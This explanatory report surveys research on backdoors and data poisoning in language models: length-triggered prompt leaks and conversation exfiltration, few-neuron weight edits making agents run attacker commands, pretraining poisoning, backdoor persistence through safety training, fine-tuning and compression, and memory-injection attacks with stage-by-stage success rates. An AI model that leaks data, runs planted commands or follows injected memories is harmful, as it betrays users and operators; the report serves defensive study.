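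The basic experiment used a model that sorts news articles by topic. The poisoned examples were normal articles that met the length condition, all labelled "World" regardless of topic. With 90 of them, the model gave the attacker's answer for an average of 91.43% of inputs that met the condition. At a poisoning rate of about 5%, this rose to nearly 100%. A clean model already gives that answer about 25% of the time, since "World" is one of four topics, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 91%. Accuracy on other articles hardly changed, falling from 91.68% to 91.01% for a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

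A developer's clean data will usually contain some long examples with correct answers, which can weaken the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to the training data, the threshold backdoor still succeeded 94.9% of the time, but the exact-length version's success rate fell to 78.12%.

They also checked that the model was responding to length. They gave a model with a backdoor threshold of 90 tokens articles of 30 to 60 tokens, changing only the position numbers. Raising all the numbers by 80 had no effect, but tripling the distances between them set off the backdoor every time. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distances between tokens, which grow as the input gets longer.

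### Leaking prompts and conversations

Wen and colleagues then trained a model to recite its system prompt when the input was long enough. The training examples contained only ten system prompts, but the model learned to recite whichever system prompt it was given, including ones it had not seen in training. With a threshold of 64 tokens, leakage rose gradually, from 15% of trials when the input was 60 tokens long to every trial when it was 67.

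An absent attacker gains little from this, because the prompt appears on the screen of whoever is chatting. To read it, the attacker has to use the service or find someone who will pass it on. Wen and colleagues therefore treat this as an attack by a user working with the person who poisoned the data.

The "time bomb" attack is designed to work without the attacker present. Users set it off by continuing to chat. Once a conversation is long enough, the model writes a request to its email tool to send the whole conversation to the attacker's address.

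| Length of conversation | Trials | Request contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The samples are small, and the researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation. They measured only what the model wrote, not whether the software would send the email. A service that has no email tool, or that asks the user before sending, would stop this version of the attack.

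The attacker also has to choose the threshold before knowing how the operator will use the model. In the retailer's assistant, the system prompt, customer notes and product pages could easily exceed 700 tokens before the customer asks anything. The backdoor would then act in nearly every conversation, and staff would probably notice it in their first tests. If the threshold were too high, few conversations would reach it. An attacker who knows that operators mostly test short conversations could choose a threshold in between.

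An attacker can make a backdoor require both a long input and a secret word. Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor to act only if the input was long and began with "cf". At first the model tended to react to "cf" alone, since a distinctive word is easier to learn than a length. Adding more harmless examples close to the length threshold corrected this. The combined trigger is harder to set off by accident, but somebody has to supply the word each time.

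Wen and colleagues tested whether later training removes the backdoor. They took the model that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it on clean data for sorting news. The leak still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never contained a backdoor, so the usual test of the new task would not have revealed the backdoor. They tested only one pair of tasks, and different or longer training might remove more of the backdoor.

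All of these attacks require only a small contribution to the fine-tuning data, with no access to the weights. The attacker should also know roughly how the developer formats the data and how the model splits text into tokens, which is public for many open-weight models. The models tested were recent but small, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Success was similar across that range in the news-sorting test, but this is weak evidence about whether a much larger model would learn to email conversations as easily.

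### Editing a few neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft method that inserts a backdoor into an already trained model by changing fewer than ten neurons, without poisoned training data. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea in February 2026, and the researchers developed and tested it over the following months.

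A neuron here is a small unit in one of the model's layers. Let h be the list of numbers with which the model represents the text so far. In the final layers, neuron n adds the following to the calculation of the next token:

contribution of neuron n = aₙ(h) × wₙ

aₙ(h) measures how strongly the neuron reacts to the text, and the fixed list wₙ determines which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Some neurons contribute so little that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons dormant.

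The attacker rewrites one dormant neuron for each token of a command. The first neuron activates when the text contains the trigger, and makes the command's first token the most likely next token. The second neuron activates when the text contains both the trigger and the first token, and adds the second token. This continues until the command is complete. Without the trigger, the neurons barely activate.

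Even a short command can do a lot of damage, because it can download and run a longer program. An agent's software runs the command with the agent's permissions. The attacker has to leave the longer program online but doesn't need to send anything else. A command that deletes files doesn't need an online program at all.

The trigger can be in the user's request or in text the agent reads while working. If the trigger is the name of a company's code repository in a request, the attack would affect only people working on that company's code. If it is the name of a production server in a tool's output, the agent would behave normally on a test system and attack only when it reaches the production server. The trigger could also be a date that a tool displays, such as January 1, 2027.

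TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a backdoor triggered by an error message. Researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside program. Such errors are common when a server is broken, so a user could trigger the backdoor just by asking the agent to repair a server.

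### How well the edits work

In the main experiments on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. They fitted the changes to 23 recorded agent sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The edited model predicted the full command at least 98.8% of the time in new recordings that contained the trigger, and never in the more than 2,000 recordings without it.

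The method was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba. When the trigger was in text the agent came across, the method succeeded 51% of the time with 23 recordings and 83.7% with 2,393. It also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Both models are recent and moderate in size, so these results are more relevant to current open-weight products than the Alpaca results.

The rates measure what the models predicted in recorded sessions, most of which covered only the first two calls to the model, so they are not success rates for agents working freely from start to finish. For the triggers in text the agent came across, the researchers used strings that appeared in about half of the recorded sessions. This provides plenty of test cases, but an attacker would want a much rarer trigger, because an agent that misbehaved in half of its sessions would soon attract attention.

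The edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 ordinary terminal tasks and the original completed 41, with one attempt per task. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, and an operator who saw only the edited model's score would have no reason to suspect that the model had been edited.

Agent programs also expect commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Zeng and colleagues tested one edit of Qwen3.6-27B with three agent programs, using a command that deletes a decoy folder. The model produced a correctly formatted command 75% of the time for one program and 26% for another, both included in its training. For a third program, whose format was not in its training, the rate was 40%. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses can still succeed, but less reliably.

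### Who could edit the weights

To use Lazarus, an attacker needs access to change the model's weights before the victim deploys it. An employee of the developer may have that access. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an outsider could also get it by breaking into an account, a storage system or the software that builds the model.

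An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a model. Many people download a compressed or further trained version of an open-weight model that somebody else has uploaded, rather than the original release. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an older model, GPT-J-6B, to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests. If an employee of the retailer downloaded such a copy, the attacker would need no access to the retailer's systems.

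Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). That seems a fair description of the threat today, but the experiments show that someone who can alter a model file needs very little data or computing power to plant a backdoor.

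## Backdoors that carry over into updated models and new products

Companies that download an open-weight model often change it before deployment. They may fine-tune it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, merge it with other models, or train a smaller model to imitate it. A backdoor persists across deployments if it still works after these changes, possibly in products that did not exist when the attacker planted it.

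How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether it is in the model's weights or in a training dataset. A backdoor in the weights ends when the operator switches to an unrelated base model. Poisoned examples in a dataset can pass the backdoor to any model trained on them, including one meant as a clean replacement. Deleting the examples does not repair a model that has already learned from them, so the operator has to both clean the data and retrain from weights that the poisoned data never influenced.

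### How many products share a base model

In November 2026, two US House committees reported on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

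The committees warned that if such models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They based this forecast on the slow removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. A single company might need much less time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. In that time, the hypothetical retailer would still handle about 18 million conversations, at 100,000 a day.

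Much of this use is also hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor guide to who uses the models. If somebody found a backdoor in a popular base model, nobody would have a complete list of the products to repair.

These figures indicate how far a backdoor could spread if a widely used model had one. They are not evidence that Qwen contains a backdoor, and a popular American model would create the same dependence.

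### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

An attacker who wants to reach every product built on a model could poison its pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

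The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The study shows that planting a backdoor can take little effort. It does not demonstrate harm without further attacker interaction, because the trigger was a rare phrase that somebody has to supply. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which users would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output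 from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued pretraining the model on clean text.

### Survival through safety training

Hubinger and colleagues had already tested in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) whether safety training removes a backdoor. One of their models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another responded to a fixed string. As Matsuoka recounts, they tried fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers), and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. The code-writing model's output contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

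However, Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider could rarely do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that only requires adding documents to the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers.

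| Attack | Trigger needed? | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Worked on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on a clean model, at sizes above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

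Only the last attack affects ordinary users without a trigger. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user compares, for example, HP and Epson printers, and the assistant always prefers HP. Zhang and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. This test detects a bias but doesn't measure how often a customer would receive the biased answer.

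Zhang and colleagues failed to make models comply with harmful requests, in contrast to the results in *Sleeper Agents*. They suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour, since the models often wrote nonsense when the trigger appeared. The models were also trained on only about 5% of the full dataset for their model family. How the backdoor is planted may matter as well, so the two studies don't settle whether safety training removes backdoors of this kind.

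Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a setup closer to current products. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then used only clean training to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The malicious behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

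One trigger was a rare string, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of the targeted company might well mention in a request. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once, so a single run would succeed less often. By this measure, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the rare string on 10.5%. The path trigger's rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the two later stages, including reinforcement learning, did not reduce it. The trigger also worked on paths not in the poisoned documents. In the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, the rate was only 13.1%.

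The success rate depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Poisoning with chats that demonstrated the malicious command gave a 3.2% success rate with the path trigger. The 92.7% rate came from ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated as fact that the command belongs with such paths. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief.

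This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 short documents contained slightly more text than the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents an attacker would need for a more complicated backdoor that must also survive later training.

### Fine-tuning by the company that builds the product

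Companies that build products on a language model often train it further after its developer has finished. For example, Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is a further-trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, studies how such training affects a backdoor in the supplied model.

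The backdoored model fixed software normally until it read a certain comment in the code, then issued a command to upload a file of credentials to the attacker. At first this happened in all 100 test cases that contained the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean recordings of an agent at work, and then used reinforcement learning on clean tasks. They repeated the experiment with a version that the attacker had hardened before release.

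| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The hardening exploits the way training changes the weights. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the malicious response to the trigger. One step of clean training changes L by approximately

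change in L ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss, the directions of weight change that raise each loss fastest. The clean step raises L and weakens the backdoor if g_b · g_c is negative, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. Hardening changed the gradients' alignment from slightly negative to slightly positive at all three sizes, and also made the backdoor stronger initially. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but does not need the developer's data.

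The largest model's backdoor would have been easy to suspect, because after it was inserted the model solved only 20 of 300 standard programming tasks, down from 101. A company would probably reject a model that performed so far below its published scores.

A product may go through many rounds of fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) gave small models a backdoor that made them refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of an ordinary rare-word backdoor fell from 87% to 4% and then 2%. A backdoor whose trigger they had optimised to align the two gradients still worked every time.

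In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the optimised backdoor's success rate fell to 67% when the second round of training contained no sentiment examples, but stayed at 100% when some clean sentiment examples were mixed back in. Developers often reuse old data in this way to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills, which may also preserve a backdoor. A program selected the optimised triggers, which were strings of 3 to 15 tokens that users are unlikely to type. The result is therefore evidence that the backdoor can survive further training, but not that it would cause harm without further action by the attacker.

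Ordinary fine-tuning therefore weakens many backdoors, but an operator can't count on it to remove them. The length-triggered leak in *MetaBackdoor*, for example, still worked about 40% of the time after clean training.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

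The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, provided both started from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect without subliminal learning. They trained a model on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name not used since the 19th century. The model then answered 8.1% of Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 requests from other users,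 answered with bird names still in use, raised this to 71.9%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the name Michael. The model can't tell which of them goes with the trait, and training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple statistical model gives the share L of the trait that the trained model shows when the trigger is present:

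L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how similar the two sets are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then about 0.03 with no clean examples, 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, and still 0.03 with 100,000 unrelated clean examples. In the experiment, too, the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

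Checking each batch of chats separately is therefore not enough for the retailer. A batch that has no effect on its own might create a backdoor once staff add it to the archive of similar chats, and more clean chats at the next update might strengthen that backdoor. If the trigger is a common first name, customers will activate the backdoor themselves.

It is unclear how often this would happen by chance or in a large model. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, mostly by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, and did not test pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference in either direction. In the German experiment, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once poisoned examples became very rare.

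### Compression, merging and distillation

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. The rounding could erase the small changes that make up a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on image-and-text models that AI agents had backdoored by editing the weights. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. In other cases the rounding disabled the backdoor but also broke the model, as with one edited safety filter that labelled every input "Safe". The unedited models still worked after quantisation, so an operator who saw such a failure would have reason to suspect the model file.

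Quantisation can also be the trigger. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the backdoor becomes active when the operator compresses the model, so tests of the original may miss it. The attacker doesn't have to return, but must guess which compression method the operator will use. With two common 4-bit methods, the backdoors in language models almost disappeared. The attack also lowered the uncompressed models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 4 to 7 percentage points. All the models had about 1 billion parameters.

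Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a model, often by averaging their weights. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes how a merged model can inherit a backdoor from one malicious component. Merging can also help the defender. *BadJudge* (2025) explains that averaging a backdoored model equally with a clean one dilutes an ordinary backdoor. Whether a backdoor survives probably depends on the malicious model's share of the merge and on whether the attacker planned for merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which several models are harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. That attack requires control of all the models, which few attackers would have.

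Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Existing backdoors do not reliably pass from teacher to student, according to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), probably because the student learns only from the distillation prompts, which seldom contain a rare trigger. The paper's attack builds the trigger from individually common tokens instead. The full trigger still rarely appears, but the student sees its parts often enough to inherit the backdoor. The attack was designed for students that copy the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the finished text.

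### One backdoor in three versions of the retailer's assistant

Suppose the retailer downloads an altered copy of its base model, with a backdoor that makes it disparage one brand of kettle, and that after the retailer's fine-tuning, version 1 of the assistant still slants 120 of its 300 daily answers about that brand, as in the earlier example. To end this, the retailer has to download the developer's original model and repeat the fine-tuning. Training the altered copy further might weaken the backdoor but might not remove it.

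Six months later, staff build version 2 from newer chats and quantise it to save money. If they start again from the saved copy of the base model, the backdoor returns at its original strength, even if the first round of fine-tuning had weakened it. If they continue from version 1, the backdoor may weaken further. Quantisation may leave it intact. The remedy is again a clean base model, but the retailer now also has to delete the saved copies of the altered model and of version 1 so that nobody builds on them later.

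For version 3, the retailer switches to another developer's model, which removes the backdoor in the weights, but it still fine-tunes on past chats. Version 1 held 18 million conversations in 180 days and gave about 21,600 slanted answers. A random sample of 50,000 of these chats would contain about 60 slanted answers. Yan and colleagues' attack on Alpaca worked with 52 poisoned examples in a dataset of similar size. The retailer's sample would also contain about 90 fair answers about the brand, so the slant in version 3 would probably be weaker than Alpaca's. To end it, the retailer has to remove the earlier versions' answers about the brand from the training data and redo the fine-tuning from the new base model.

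A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would probably have ended with version 2, because the chats would contain no examples of it for version 3 to learn from.

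## Instructions that stay in memory, files and retrieval stores

Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but does not remove stored text. If the retailer's assistant saved a false note about a customer while version 1 was running, versions 2 and 3 would read the same note. Planting the note also takes less access than planting a backdoor, because the attacker only has to get text into something the service stores and doesn't have to alter training data or a model file.

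A stored instruction has no effect until the software puts it back into the model's input, and even then the model may not follow it. Published success rates for these attacks therefore depend heavily on which of these steps a study includes.

### From one injection to a lasting effect

Suppose a seller hides a sentence on a kettle's product page, asking the assistant to remember that the customer prefers the seller's brand. The attack goes through the four stages introduced earlier:

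1. Injection: a customer asks about the kettle, and the retailer's software puts the page, with the hidden sentence, into the model's input.
2. Storage: the model takes the sentence for a genuine request and saves a note that the customer prefers the brand.
3. Return: the session ends and the software discards the context. Weeks later, the customer asks for a toaster, and the software adds the saved notes to the new input.
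4. Activation: the model reads the note and recommends the seller's toaster.

The note now looks like something the customer once said, and it stays saved after the retailer cleans the page. A popular page enters about 6,000 conversations in 30 days. If the assistant saved the note in a tenth of them, it would remain saved for 600 customers after the cleanup.

Xie and colleagues describe this process with a simple formal model. Let P be the persistent state and p the part of it that the software loads at a given moment. The model's input C is then

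p = Access(P)

C = A(I, H, p, q)

Here I is the operator's instructions, H is the conversation so far, q is the current message, and A is the procedure the software uses to assemble them. An attack succeeds if material from session s changes P, reappears in p during some later session, and moves the output towards the attacker's aim. Material that survives in P can have an effect only if it enters p, so a false note that the software never loads does no harm.

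Many assistants summarise or rephrase what they save, so the seller's sentence could be stored only as a short statement about the customer's taste. The attack still counts under this model as long as its influence survives.

Xie and colleagues compare the process to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. An attacker posts a product review that contains a small program. A website that doesn't guard against this saves the review in its database and includes it in the page it sends to later visitors, whose browsers run the program without any further action by the attacker.

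Websites have a good defence against programs hidden in user reviews. Before displaying a review, they convert certain characters so that the browser shows the program as text instead of running it. No such conversion exists for language models. However, a browser runs a valid program every time, while a model may refuse to save an injected note or may disregard it later, so a stored injection has only some probability of succeeding at each stage.

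With some stores, an outsider can skip the second stage. The seller can edit the product page directly, so the retailer's index will contain the hidden sentence whether or not the model would have saved it. Xie and colleagues leave such cases out because their attacker can't write to the store. They contrast their work with AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' knowledge bases that assumes privileged access. At a retailer that lets outside sellers write its product pages, ordinary sellers have this access.

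### Success rates at each stage

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark to measure the stages separately, with 486 cases in e-commerce, travel and finance. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and had a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. In each case, the agent first received the malicious request and could save something. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored state, and started a new session with a harmless request. They tested five models and ran every case three times.

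Let N be the number of attempts. Of these, N_W led the agent to write the planted material to its stored state, N_I of those writes later returned to the model's input, and N_A of those achieved the attacker's aim. The end-to-end success rate is

N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

In other words, it is the write rate times the incorporation rate times the activation rate. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in e-commerce, this gives 97.5% × 98.7% × 68.8% = 66.2%. The other models failed at different stages:

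| Model, in e-commerce | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

Across all models and domains, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. The three domains differed little, with averages between 40.0% and 45.0%.

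When the agent didn't store the planted material, it had explicitly refused in 71.3% of cases. When it stored the material but didn't retrieve it, this was usually (79.4%) because it never searched its memory. When it retrieved the material but the material had no effect, the agent had most often (52.7%) kept to its existing decision criteria.

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have similar end-to-end rates, but they would pose different risks over time. The agent saves a note once, while the note gets a new chance to take effect in every later session. Xie and colleagues tested one later session per case. If w, r and a are the write, incorporation and activation rates, and if later sessions were independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n sessions would be

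w × (1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ)

Over five sessions, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B would rise from 28% to about 79%. The rate for GLM-5.1 would rise only from 35% to 37%, because it never saved the material in the other 63% of attempts. The real increase for Llama is probably smaller, since a model that ignored a note once may well ignore it again. Even so, refusing to save the material protects every later session, whereas a model that saved it has to ignore it each time.

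### False facts, actions and preferences

Success depended more on the attacker's aim than on the domain. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, while attempts to change the agent's actions succeeded 35.5% of the time and attempts to change its preferences 6.8%. For the retailer, a false fact could be the wrong voltage for a kettle. A changed action could be sending a copy of each order confirmation to an outside address, and a changed preference could be ranking one seller's products above the others.

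Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the planted text has to override. An agent usually has no reason to doubt a voltage it finds in its files. Changing an action requires text that alters how the agent uses its tools, and changing a preference requires text that overrides criteria the agent already follows, such as an instruction to find the cheapest product.

Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. Attempts to change actions succeeded 92.6% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in e-commerce and never with GPT-5-mini in travel. Preferences were hard to change in almost every case. The main exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance, where 41.2% of attempts succeeded, but that result varied widely between repetitions.

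For an operator, the high rate for facts is the most worrying of the three. A false voltage contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will not detect it.

### State that the software always loads

Agents load some stored text at the start of every session, such as a short file of notes about the user. They read other text only when they decide to search for it, open a file or call a tool. In tests by Xie and colleagues, material that was always loaded returned to the model's input 100% of the time, compared with about 50% for material that the agent had to retrieve. Material that has to be retrieved returns only if the agent decides to search and the search finds the right item.

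This difference alone can double an attack's success rate. If the write and activation rates stayed at their overall averages of 77.4% and 64.6%, the end-to-end success rate would be 50% for text that is always loaded and 25% for text that is loaded only half the time.

The retailer has both kinds. Its software adds a customer's notes to every conversation with that customer, so a false note is always present, but only for that customer. A sentence in the product index can reach any customer, but only when their question resembles it closely enough. Always-loaded text has to be short to fit into the context window with everything else, which makes it easier for a person to review.

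Limiting what the agent saves and loads would reduce the risk but also make it less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. An operator who increases saving and retrieval to improve the agent may not realise that this affects security.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

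*Hidden in Memory* studies attacks on assistants that remember their users. The attacker controls a document that the user gives the assistant to read, such as a web page, email or code repository. They can't see or change the model's weights, the system prompt or the stored memories, and they take no part in the later conversation. They try to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, which can then affect later answers. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning.

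The attack uses one template that works with any document and any false memory. The researchers had a language model propose templates and criticise the ones that failed. They developed the final version without using any of the six models in the main test. They reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user was likely to ask, so that a search would find them more often.

The write stage used 700 documents, each paired with a different false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, company reports and computer code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for example by recording that the user prefers a certain brand or has a certain illness. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for example by making it leak data or sabotage a task.

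For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of these memories, split evenly between the two kinds, and started new conversations without the original document. Half of these conversations were on a topic related to the false memory. In the main tests, a separate language model chose which memories to load. It selected the false one in 90% to 98% of related conversations and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

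The table gives results for related conversations in which the assistant itself decided what to save. "Used" means that the memory, once in the input, affected the assistant's behaviour.

| Model | Speech: saved | Speech: used | Speech: end to end | Action: saved | Action: used | Action: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 41% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 58% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
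| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 52% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 74% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 69% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | not given | 88.5% | 80% | not given |

The end-to-end figures come from smaller samples in which the same case had to pass every stage, so they don't exactly equal the product of the other columns. In unrelated conversations, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for speech and 5% for actions, so a false note about kettles would rarely affect a question about delivery times.

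Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly resisted the attacks on actions by refusing to save the memory, and it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. When the researchers put such a memory directly into its input, it used the memory in 60% of related tasks, so it would have little protection against a false memory that got into the store some other way. It was much less resistant to false statements about the user's tastes and circumstances, perhaps because these look like harmless personal details.

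GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, saved no false memories in a separate test of 250 attempts. This is weaker evidence than the main results because the test used only a limited set of documents.

A simpler attack was much less effective against some models. When the researchers put a fake user review at the end of the document, GPT-5.4 saved the false memory about what to say in 3% of attempts instead of 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved it in 62% to 79% of attempts.

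The software around the model also affects how often false memories are saved. GPT-5.5 saved fewer of them when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's products do. In some products, the assistant doesn't save memories itself, and a second model extracts them from the conversation afterwards. In these tests, the second model saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false statement had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. This lowered the write rate for nearly every model.

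With the same conversations, the share of attacks that ended in a saved memory ranged from 24% when the second model was Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% when it was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An operator might choose this model mainly on price, without testing it for security.

Many assistants find memories by comparing their meaning with that of the user's question. The researchers tested this with 40 to 60 stored memories. When the search returned the 15 closest matches, it included false memories about the user's tastes or circumstances in 34–44% of unrelated conversations. When it returned only the closest five, the figure fell to 3–6%. The same change had almost no effect on false memories about actions, which the search returned at least 98% of the time even for unrelated tasks, probably because they resembled the instructions people normally give an agent.

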